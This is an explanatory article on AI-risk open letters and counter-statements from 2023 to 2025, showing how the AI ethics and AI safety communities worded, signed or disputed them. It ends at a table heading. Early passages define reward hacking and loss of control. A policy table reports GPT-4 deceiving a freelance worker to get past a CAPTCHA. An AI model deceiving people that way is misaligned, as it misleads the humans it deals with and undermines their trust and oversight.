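# AI open letters and red-line appeals that sought support from both AI ethics and AI safety, 2023–2025

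## Two research communities and the appeals addressed to both

Between March 2023 and October 2025, campaign groups, academics and employees of AI companies published open letters and short statements on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Several organisers hoped for signatures from two groups of researchers who rarely work together. The present-harm camp, whose field is usually called AI ethics, studies harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The catastrophic-risk camp, whose field is usually called AI safety, worries about mass-casualty misuse of AI and about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A cross-camp appeal is a public statement that sought signatures from both camps, whether or not it got them.

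### What each camp studies and where it publishes

The catastrophic-risk camp grew out of philosophy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if someone built a machine far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could control such a machine if its makers used current methods, and that humanity would die out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into five problems engineers could work on. Two of them are reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended, and scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. The other three concern harmful side effects, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions in use differ from those in training.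 Effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field.

The present-harm camp draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Fairness researchers look for bias in training data and models. Accountability researchers ask who should be held responsible, legally and within institutions, when an automated decision harms someone, and transparency researchers try to make such decisions understandable to the people they affect.

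Suppose a bank's model turns down loan applicants from certain postcodes. In Roytburg and Miller's account of the two traditions, an AI safety researcher would tend to conclude that the developers had given the system the wrong objective and look for a better one. An AI ethics researcher would point to the history of unequal lending behind the data and ask whose interests the objective served.

Each camp also has a standing complaint about the other. From the ethics side, the distraction claim is that present harms lose attention, money or regulation to a focus on extinction or superintelligence (AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks). In the other direction, engineers complain that "justice" and "inclusivity" are too vague to act on when building a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these complaints lie behind the separation of the two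 literatures, but they do not test this.

The main conference for AI ethics research is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Safety papers go to the large machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and to SaTML, a smaller one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, has published both kinds. But much of the writing on catastrophic risk has appeared outside conferences. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asking AI labs for a six-month halt, cites twelve works in its first reference note, and most of those on catastrophic risk are books or preprints.

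### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and longtermism

One of the twelve was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published at FAccT in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They asked whether a language model can be too big. They argued that training ever larger models takes a great deal of money and energy, and that the people harmed by the environmental damage seldom benefit from the models. They also argued that text scraped in bulk from the web over-represents dominant views, and that nobody can properly document a dataset of that size. A language model, they said, combines words according to how they tend to occur together, without reference to meaning (hence "parrots"), yet readers take its fluent output for the words of someone who means them. They recommended that developers weigh the financial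 and environmental costs before building, curate and document their data, and look for research directions other than scale.

The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She objected, and her job ended within days. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Later accounts are sometimes imprecise about who left Google. The news article *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* describes all four authors as "pushed out of Google", although Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

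Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). When the Future of Life Institute cited the four authors' paper in support of a pause, they published a reply through DAIR (DAIR Institute, 2023). They attributed the letter to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. The four also wrote that longtermism "ignores the actual harms" of today's systems, which is their criticism of it rather than part of the definition.

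### What each camp asks of government

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause on their own. It also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

Most present-harm groups start with the companies that deploy AI now and the people who live with the results. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) rejected industry self-regulation and called for rights-based rules that hold companies accountable. The DAIR authors wanted developers to disclose their training data and model architectures and to take responsibility for their products' outputs. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) joined 86 other groups in asking the US Congress to focus on current harms and consult the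 communities that suffer them. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on the eve of his AI Safety Summit. Their main request was also to be included in the discussions. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their complaint that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities whom AI affects most.

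These lists overlap more than the tone of the arguments suggests. Both camps want developers to answer for harm. The DAIR authors said they agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and had proposed them first. The camps differ mainly over which systems to regulate. A pause on training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" would not cover a crude algorithm that denies someone health care, and in a June 2023 statement FAccT researchers expressed concern about harm from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability".

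### People who fit both camps, or neither

That FAccT statement drew support from both communities. Its more than 250 signatories include Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, all prominent critics of biased AI, and David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy, who work on catastrophic risk. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, signed both this statement and the extinction statement of the previous month. Some research is also hard to assign to one community. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was presented at FAccT, though its subject, AI that acts with growing independence, is a popular one among safety researchers.

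Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers by keyword and found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. That probably overstates the mixing, because one stray keyword is enough to count an author in both. Still, many people openly hold both concerns. VentureBeat quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who signed the FAccT statement, describing a working group whose members agreed that "present-day harms" and "uncertain hazards" both deserve urgent attention.

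The trade union confederations, consumer groups and digital rights organisations that sent the letter to Sunak belong to neither research community, and they had their own reasons to object to a summit that left them out.

### What an open letter can do, and what a signature does not prove

Organisers have been fairly open about why they publish lists of signatories. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, and said it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge is a stronger condition than widespread agreement. Everyone in a department may privately worry about AI but keep quiet because they think the others would laugh. A public list removes that reason for silence, because each person can see that the others worry and that everyone else can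 see it too. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* quotes an organiser who said that researchers had been "silently speaking among each other". Two years later the Future of Life Institute gave the same reason for its *Statement on Superintelligence*, also using the phrase "common knowledge".

A letter can also win press coverage. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). That is the institute's own assessment, but the DAIR authors, who opposed the letter, also noticed the coverage and wrote that they were dismayed at how positive it was.

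A letter can also help politicians defend a bold proposal by showing that someone respectable already supports it. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) went to eight members of Congress and endorsed a federal licensing scheme much like one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed. Encode Justice is a youth movement with a record of work on algorithmic bias, so its joining the institute showed Congress that more than one kind of group supported licensing.

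A signature does not prove that the signer agrees with the whole text. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, signed the pause letter and then wrote that he did not share other signers' fear that machines would soon improve themselves, as GBH (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) carries a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. In the first days, the list included fake signatures for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and the institute then began to verify new names. A missing name is even harder to interpret, since the person may have refused to sign or may never have seen the letter.

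### The main texts, March 2023 to October 2025

The pause letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023). Two days later the DAIR authors put the total above 2,000, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 names on the extinction statement on the day of its release. Anyone could sign the pause letter, whereas the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". (A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is to be off limits under all circumstances.) TIME counted thirteen signers of "A Right to Warn", a letter by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

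The table includes counter-statements, which are collective texts that dispute the priorities of another appeal or event. The DAIR reply and the letter to Sunak are clear examples. The FAccT statement is a milder one, since it asks for policy that draws on research its signers already have and doesn't attack a rival appeal.

| Date | Text | Organiser | Demand | Signatures at launch | Count from |
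| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | Reply to the pause letter (counter-statement) | DAIR Institute | Regulate for transparency, accountability and fair labour | 4 authors | PC Gamer |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk from AI a global priority | Over 350 | Goudarzi |
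| June 2023 | Statement on AI Harms and Policy (counter-statement) | FAccT executive committee | Use existing research and tools in policy | Over 150 | VentureBeat |
| 17 October 2023 | Letter to the US Congress | Coalition of rights groups | Centre current harms in regulation | 87 organisations | Human Rights Watch |
| 25 October 2023 | AI Licensing for a Better Future | Encode Justice, Future of Life Institute | License advanced and high-risk AI | 2 organisations | Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute |
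| 30 October 2023 | Letter to Rishi Sunak (counter-statement) | Connected by Data, Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group | Give affected communities an equal seat | Over 100 | Cantwell-Corn |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn | Current and former AI company employees | Protect staff who raise concerns about risk | 13, six of them anonymous | TIME |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society | Agree international red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations (2026 count) | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
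| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public accept it | 71,390 (later count) | Future of Life Institute |

The institute's pages date the pause letter to 22 March 2023 and the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, both earlier than the public release. Two more letters from this period made narrow demands, one on legal protection for outside testers of AI models (2024) and one on OpenAI's corporate structure (2025). Naming both kinds of harm did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from late 2023, also begins with "current and future harms", and its signers wanted AI models to be more openly available.

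### Two questions and the evidence for each

How did organisers word these appeals to widen support, and did AI ethics scholars sign them?

The first evidence on wording is the text of each appeal. It helps to separate the demand (the sentence on what should be done) from the preamble (the surrounding text with its concerns and reasons), because an organiser who adds discrimination or job losses to the preamble may please the present-harm camp without changing what anyone has to do. Researchers cannot infer the drafters' motives from the text alone, so they also need the organisers' own explanations. Interviews with signers can then show whether the wording mattered to them. Experiments and polls can help test the distraction claim, on which many refusals rest, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

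Answering the second question requires counting the AI ethics scholars who signed. An AI ethics scholar here is a person whose published research is mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency or the social effects of AI. Being well known or having "ethics" in a job title is not enough. Published refusals and counter-statements explain why some people objected, but they only cover those who felt strongly enough to write. Co-authorship records provide a baseline, because the significance of a handful of ethics scholars on a list depends on how often the two communities already collaborate. What governments and companies did afterwards matters to both questions, because one fear behind the refusals was that lawmakers would respond to the extinction warnings and neglect present harms.

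## The texts of 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits each published a warning about AI signed by prominent people. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter has roughly 600 words, including four rhetorical questions, a demand for a six-month pause and a list of policies. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is 22 words long and proposes no policies.

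### Drafting and release of the pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. The institute says they consulted the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute approached them. The institute did not name the nonprofits, so it is unclear whether anyone from the present-harm camp saw a draft.

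Someone then broke the embargo and shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. The wording stayed the same over the following weeks. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous posted at launch, contains the same text as the PDF that the institute issued on 5 May. This matters because the institute wrote much more about present harms in its follow-up documents than in the letter.

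### Four questions and a reference note

The institute asked its readers four questions: whether people should let machines spread "propaganda and untruth"; whether to automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones"; whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

The questions in the Future of Life Institute's letter run from a harm that people could already see to one that may never happen, so a reader who thinks the last two are science fiction can still share the concern behind the first two. The letter then says that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", a complaint about corporate power that many AI ethics researchers share.

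But propaganda and lost jobs are not the core of AI ethics research. The body of the letter does not mention bias, discrimination, surveillance, privacy or low-paid data labelers, and algorithmic bias comes up only in the references. The letter uses eight adjectives to describe what AI systems should be. "Transparent" and "trustworthy" would suit either camp, and "aligned" comes from the catastrophic-risk camp, but "fair" is missing.

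The first reference note lists twelve works alphabetically, starting with "Stochastic Parrots". That paper and Laura Weidinger and colleagues' survey of the ethical and social risks of language models are mainly about harms that AI ethics scholars study. Another work is about the labour market, and one is about how current and near-term AI could add to existential risk. The other eight are mostly about advanced AI and how to control it. They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement two months later.

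All twelve works are cited in support of a single clause, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The institute did not indicate which work supports which risk. "Stochastic Parrots" had argued that people credit language models with an understanding the models lack. A reader who had not read the paper could easily have assumed from the citation that it warned of almost the opposite, very intelligent machines. The citation gave the letter an AI ethics source but used it as evidence for a different claim. The paper's four authors objected publicly within days.

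### The six-month demand and the policy list

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts should jointly write safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

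The institute tried to make its proposal sound moderate by writing that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might at some point be important before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

The pause letter gave no measure of "powerful". In later answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. It also described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is slightly different because a smaller model can outperform a larger one.

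After its demand, the letter lists seven policies for the longer term. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief published two weeks after the letter, gives reasons and examples for most of them, which show where the ideas came from. The institute did not sort its policies into camps, so the assignment below is a judgement based on those examples.

| Policy in the pause letter | Reasons and examples in the April brief | Nearest camp |
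| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Oversight of systems that use a lot of computation or affect many people; records of incidents such as a wrongful arrest after facial recognition | Both |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and computing power | A risk assessment before a developer gets access to large amounts of specialised computing power | Catastrophic-risk |
| Provenance and watermarking | Scams with AI-generated voices and chatbots that pass for people; the leak of Meta's LLaMA model | Present-harm for synthetic media, catastrophic-risk for leaks |
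| Auditing and certification | Credit scores that discriminate against ethnic groups; tests for weaponisation and power-seeking | Both, though the opening example is a present harm |
| Liability for harm | GPT-4 deceiving a freelance worker to get past a CAPTCHA; strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems | Both |
| Public money for technical safety research | An estimate of only about 100 full-time researchers worldwide | Catastrophic-risk |
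| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No recommendation | Neither in particular |

The letter's call for watermarking could serve two audiences. A single item covers systems "to help distinguish real from synthetic and to track model leaks", but the brief treats these purposes separately. The first is labelling synthetic media so that people can spot a fake, which "Stochastic Parrots" had already recommended. The second is hiding a mark in a model's parameters so that its owner can prove who copied it, which matters most to people who fear that a dangerous model will spread.

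The jobs question received less follow-up. The letter calls for institutions to deal with economic disruption, but the brief mentions labour markets only in its introduction and recommends nothing for them, so people who signed because of that question got very little.

Discrimination, by contrast, gained prominence after the launch. Writing in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* three days after the letter came out, Akhil (2023) put "bias and discrimination" first among the harms of AI and told subscribers that the key message was "Our societies need time to adapt." The institute's answers to critics, published the same day, also put discrimination and bias first and described present and future risks as "not mutually exclusive challenges". The April brief cites a study that found large language models associate Muslims with violence.

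The institute may have been responding to criticism, since it presented its answers as a response to discussion in the media and elsewhere. It may also have cared about these harms all along, and it pointed to its earlier support for the EU's AI Act as evidence. Either way, the harm that AI ethics scholars had studied most appeared in the newsletter, the answers and the brief, but not in the letter people were signing.

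### The extinction statement, word by word

According to O'Brien, who covered the launch of the extinction statement for the Associated Press, the academic David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helped push for it. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first shared the statement with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and that it then reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

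Signers of the extinction statement agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" "should be a global priority", which implies that there is some such risk. The statement does not specify the risk's size, cause or date, so a person who puts the chance at 1% this century can sign alongside one who puts it at 50% this decade. It also does not call on any government, company or agency to do anything in particular about the risk.

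The rest of the sentence places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Both are widely accepted as serious, and governments already have treaties and agencies to deal with them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks pointed out that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, which supports acting early, and that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, which suggests that action can work.

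The comparison also makes the sentence ambiguous, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill many millions of people without ending the species. Readers can take the sentence to mean that AI might kill everybody, or only that AI is one of several large dangers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed it with the weaker meaning in mind. A few days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic.

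The center meant the stronger reading. In the headline of its press release, it called the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks told ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". Even cutting the statement to 22 words evidently didn't ensure that everyone who signed it believed the same thing.

### The preamble and present harms

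The center placed a short preamble above the sentence, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described as more than twice as long as the statement itself. The center begins the preamble by noting that specialists and the general public are increasingly discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Only the preamble had room to mention present harms, and the center named none there.

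The next sentence begins "Even so" and turns to the difficulty of voicing concern about the "most severe" risks. An AI ethics scholar could object that this implies present harms already get a hearing and extinction is neglected, whereas the distraction claim is that present harms are neglected. The sentence also ranks the risks by severity before anyone has argued for the ranking. The Center for AI Safety seems to have changed the passage later. DW quoted it at launch as referring to "AI's most severe risks", but the center's page now has "advanced AI's most severe risks". If DW copied the line accurately, the added word makes it clearer that the worry is about future systems.

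Hendrycks addressed present harms more explicitly outside the statement's text. In the press release, the center called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts of AI that people around the world already feel, and he listed misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks. In a tweet about the statement, he also named systemic bias. He told O'Brien there was no reason society could not manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of products that generate text and images while starting on the "potential catastrophes around the corner". He added that nobody was claiming GPT-4 or ChatGPT could cause such a catastrophe.

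These remarks are hard to reconcile with a crude version of the distraction claim, which holds that the organisers did not care about present harms. The statement could still divert attention in practice, because most people who heard about it would hear only its one sentence, which does not mention bias or misinformation.

### Why the center named no policy

Hendrycks told several reporters that the statement was short because the center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. He told Roose that the organisers had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped that the statement would lead others to think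 about policy.

Some early readers of the pause letter objected to its details. Cecil Burrow, a commenter on a Daily Nous post about the letter, argued that its list of policies would take six years to carry out rather than six months. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli worried that a pause would hold back the developers who took the warning seriously and let the careless ones get ahead. The philosopher Mark Alfano thought that regulating the technology was a great idea, but found too much hype in the letter and too little detail on who should do what.

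Burrow's and Sepielli's objections do not apply to the extinction statement, which contains no timetable and no call for a pause. Alfano's complaint about hype applies more strongly to it than to the pause letter, because extinction is the only AI risk it mentions.

The main trade-off between the two texts is that the longer pause letter gave people more to object to but also more reasons to sign. The Future of Life Institute accepted that some signers would agree with only part of its letter, and wrote that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK". A person who cared about audits and corporate power could sign for those reasons despite the letter's language about digital minds. The extinction statement has no clause on watermarking, for example, that might persuade someone to sign who thinks talk of extinction is misguided. Meyer wrote at the time that even this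 single sentence kept one of the most criticised features of the pause letter, its focus on long-term risks over propaganda and bias. The statement therefore kept what AI ethics scholars were most likely to reject in the pause letter, without most of what they might have liked.

Nothing in the center's stated reasons ruled out a sentence that mentioned both kinds of harm, and one more clause would hardly have made it a menu of 30 interventions. But the center was trying to make one particular worry respectable. Krueger told O'Brien that he was not wedded to any particular kind of risk, and that extinction caused by AI systems getting out of control was historically the most controversial one. Hendrycks spoke of people who had kept quiet. The "broad coalition" they had in mind seems to have been mostly scientists and executives from many fields and companies who already shared the worry. The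 press release includes "ethicists" in that coalition, but nothing in the wording was meant to win over a researcher who disagreed.

### Why company heads could sign the second text

The short statement also drew strong support from executives at AI companies. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter and had rejected its call for a voluntary pause. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

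For OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, the pause letter was a request to stop work on its successor and a rebuke to people like Altman, the "unelected tech leaders" it mentioned. The extinction statement contained no request to stop anything. Altman's stated objection to the pause letter was that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word extinction statement hardly had more nuance, but did drop the pause. He thought the lack of detail appealed strongly to the company heads because it played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next.

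The names on the pause letter mostly fit this explanation. Some company heads signed it, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but the institute said that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", and neither firm was an obvious member of it. Several DeepMind research scientists signed as individuals, but Hassabis did not. Mostaque later signed the extinction statement too, as did the company heads who would have had to carry out the pause and had not signed the letter.

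Wording was probably not the only reason. Meyer recounts that Hinton did not sign the first letter because he avoided criticising any company while Google employed him. The politics had also changed, which made signing a warning a smaller step at the end of May than it would have been in March. During May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that advanced AI needed government intervention, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden to discuss regulation.

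Because the statement proposed no remedy, people with conflicting plans could also support it. Altman favoured government licences for the makers of the most advanced models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Future of Life Institute had not drafted the statement but endorsed it on the day of release. Its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) supplied the policies that the center had left out. Two of them, licensing and an international agency, were close to Altman's. The institute also wanted a pause, restrictions on releasing the most powerful models openly, and approval before deployment, modelled on drug regulation. It complained that two months after its own letter there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

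The executives' signatures brought the center most of its headlines and gave its critics a new argument. O'Brien reported the complaint that AI makers who warn of existential risk are advertising the power of their products and drawing attention away from regulating the problems those products cause now. Goudarzi asked why the people building this technology kept releasing and improving it if they feared it so much.

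## The counter-statements of 2023

"Stochastic Parrots" was cited as evidence in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and its four authors published a joint reply three days after the letter appeared. By early November, fairness researchers, civil rights groups and trade unions had also issued collective statements urging governments to deal with the AI already in use. None of these groups asked for a pause, but some made requests that also appeared in the pause letter.

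### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

In their statement for the DAIR Institute, the four authors argued mainly about responsibility. The Future of Life Institute had written of "powerful digital minds" that nobody can reliably control. The authors objected that such language treats software as an agent. They thought it led people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily and shifted blame for harm from companies to their products. Accountability, they wrote, lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

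They wrote that the pause letter "addresses none" of three ongoing harms. The first was worker exploitation and "massive data theft" by companies that build AI products. The second was the explosion of synthetic media, which in their view reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem. The third was the concentration of power in a few hands.

The claim that the letter addresses "none" of these harms is too strong. The institute's question about propaganda and its call for watermarking bear on the second harm, and its complaint about "unelected tech leaders" bears on the third. But the claim is correct for the first harm, since neither the letter nor the institute's April brief mentions the people who filter a model's outputs for low pay or the artists whose work companies use for training.

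The statement also objected that a pause would only change the speed of development. It said the race to build larger models was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", arguing that companies had chosen that path for profit and that regulation could make them choose differently. For the same reason, it rejected the institute's hope that a long "AI summer" would give society a chance to adapt, and said companies should adapt their machines to people's needs.

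They also objected to a footnote in which the institute listed eugenics, along with human cloning and two other examples, as a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had managed to pause. The institute presumably meant it as an example of successful restraint, but they replied that eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century and continues today.

### The FAccT statement

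The FAccT executive committee published its five-sentence *Statement on AI Harms and Policy* in June 2023, during the annual conference in Chicago and a few weeks after the extinction statement. The FAccT statement welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects public interests and fundamental rights. It said the field had "long anticipated" the harms now in the news and had worked out how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems. It asked policymakers to "fully deploy" the tools that already exist.

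The committee did not name any of those tools. Like the Center for AI Safety in May, it asked people to agree on a priority and left the policy open, and people with very different views signed. At least five of the pause letter's prominent signatories also signed the FAccT statement: Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Vincent Conitzer and Zachary Kenton. Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* is one of twelve works cited in the pause letter's first note, signed the FAccT statement too. At two policy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and The Future Society, the president signed the pause letter and other staff signed the FAccT statement.

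Someone who worried about extinction could sign the FAccT statement without renouncing that worry, since the statement did not call it a fantasy or attribute it to an ideology. The DAIR statement had done both, though Gebru, one of its authors, also signed the FAccT statement.

### Letters about whom governments and journalists listen to

On 8 May, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, wrote to news media and policymakers. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) summarised their complaint that the media relied heavily on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI. The experts wrote that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined the coverage, while the harms fell disproportionately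 on the experts' own communities. They asked journalists and officials to consult a wider pool of experts.

The coalition of 87 organisations that wrote to the US Congress in October made a similar request and gave more examples. In their letter, which Human Rights Watch published on the 17th, they wrote that the risks of AI "are not theoretical". They described hiring software that had created barriers for disabled people, women, older people and people of colour, and badly designed systems that had kept people from public benefits. They also described police arresting people after false facial recognition matches, and noted that the overwhelming majority of those arrested were Black. Their concerns about newer systems included fraud using manipulated audio and video, the livelihoods of creative workers, privacy, and the energy and water that language models use.

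The coalition welcomed the presence of some civil society representatives at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum in September, and asked Congress to focus on these harms in later forums and in legislation. It did not propose a specific rule, mention extinction or attack any other appeal.

### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, released an open letter to Sunak that it had coordinated with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress. (Connected by Data would itself sign a cross-camp appeal in 2025.)

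In the full letter, which the TUC published, the signatories complained that the summit's organisers had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of "frontier" systems, meaning the most advanced models. They added that the companies building those systems were now trying to shape the rules for them.

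The letter to Sunak described harms that people already experience, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. It also named biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses as a handful of technology companies gained power. Tackling these problems, it said, "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This position was milder than that of the DAIR statement, which had called the AI apocalypse a fantasy. Someone who thought future risks were serious could still sign the letter to Sunak, provided they thought rules for existing systems should come first.

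Trade unions accounted for most of the people represented by the letter's signatories. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists among the signatories the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, with 12.5 million workers; the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million; and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. These figures overlap because national federations belong to the international one. They include all members of the organisations whose leaders signed, whether or not those members had read the letter. Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also signed.

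The coordinators' comments were mostly about access. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people "have yet to be given a seat at the table". Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation that signed, called the exclusion of workers "shameful". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group raised a different problem, that the British government was itself using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. According to Cantwell-Corn, Burke thought the summit's focus on apocalyptic risks hid this.

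The letter was well covered. The organisers' log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week from 30 October, including a Financial Times exclusive and coverage on the BBC's evening television news. Some entries were general reports on the summit, but the coverage shows that critics of the extinction warnings could get into the news when they had an event to object to.

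### A statement by civil society groups at the summit

Several of the few civil society groups invited to Bletchley Park issued their own statement. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* contains more policy than the other counter-statements. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws against AI harms first. They also wanted laws requiring independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability, ways for injured people to get redress, and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They admitted they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected.

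The Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Deborah Raji signed it, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Seven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had cited a proposal the centre co-wrote on how governments could monitor computing power. Like the FAccT statement, the text allowed for both concerns. The signatories asked governments to address "the full range of risks" and described action on present harms as groundwork for dealing with later ones.

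Some opponents of extinction warnings wanted more enthusiasm about AI. Before the summit, BCS, the British professional body for computing, collected more than 1,300 signatures for a letter calling AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on information ethics, signed it. So signing a letter against "AI doom" does not show that someone wanted stricter rules for the AI in use today.

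### Where the demands coincide

The table compares what each group asked for. The column for the pause letter includes the April brief, because the letter describes most of its policies in only a few words.

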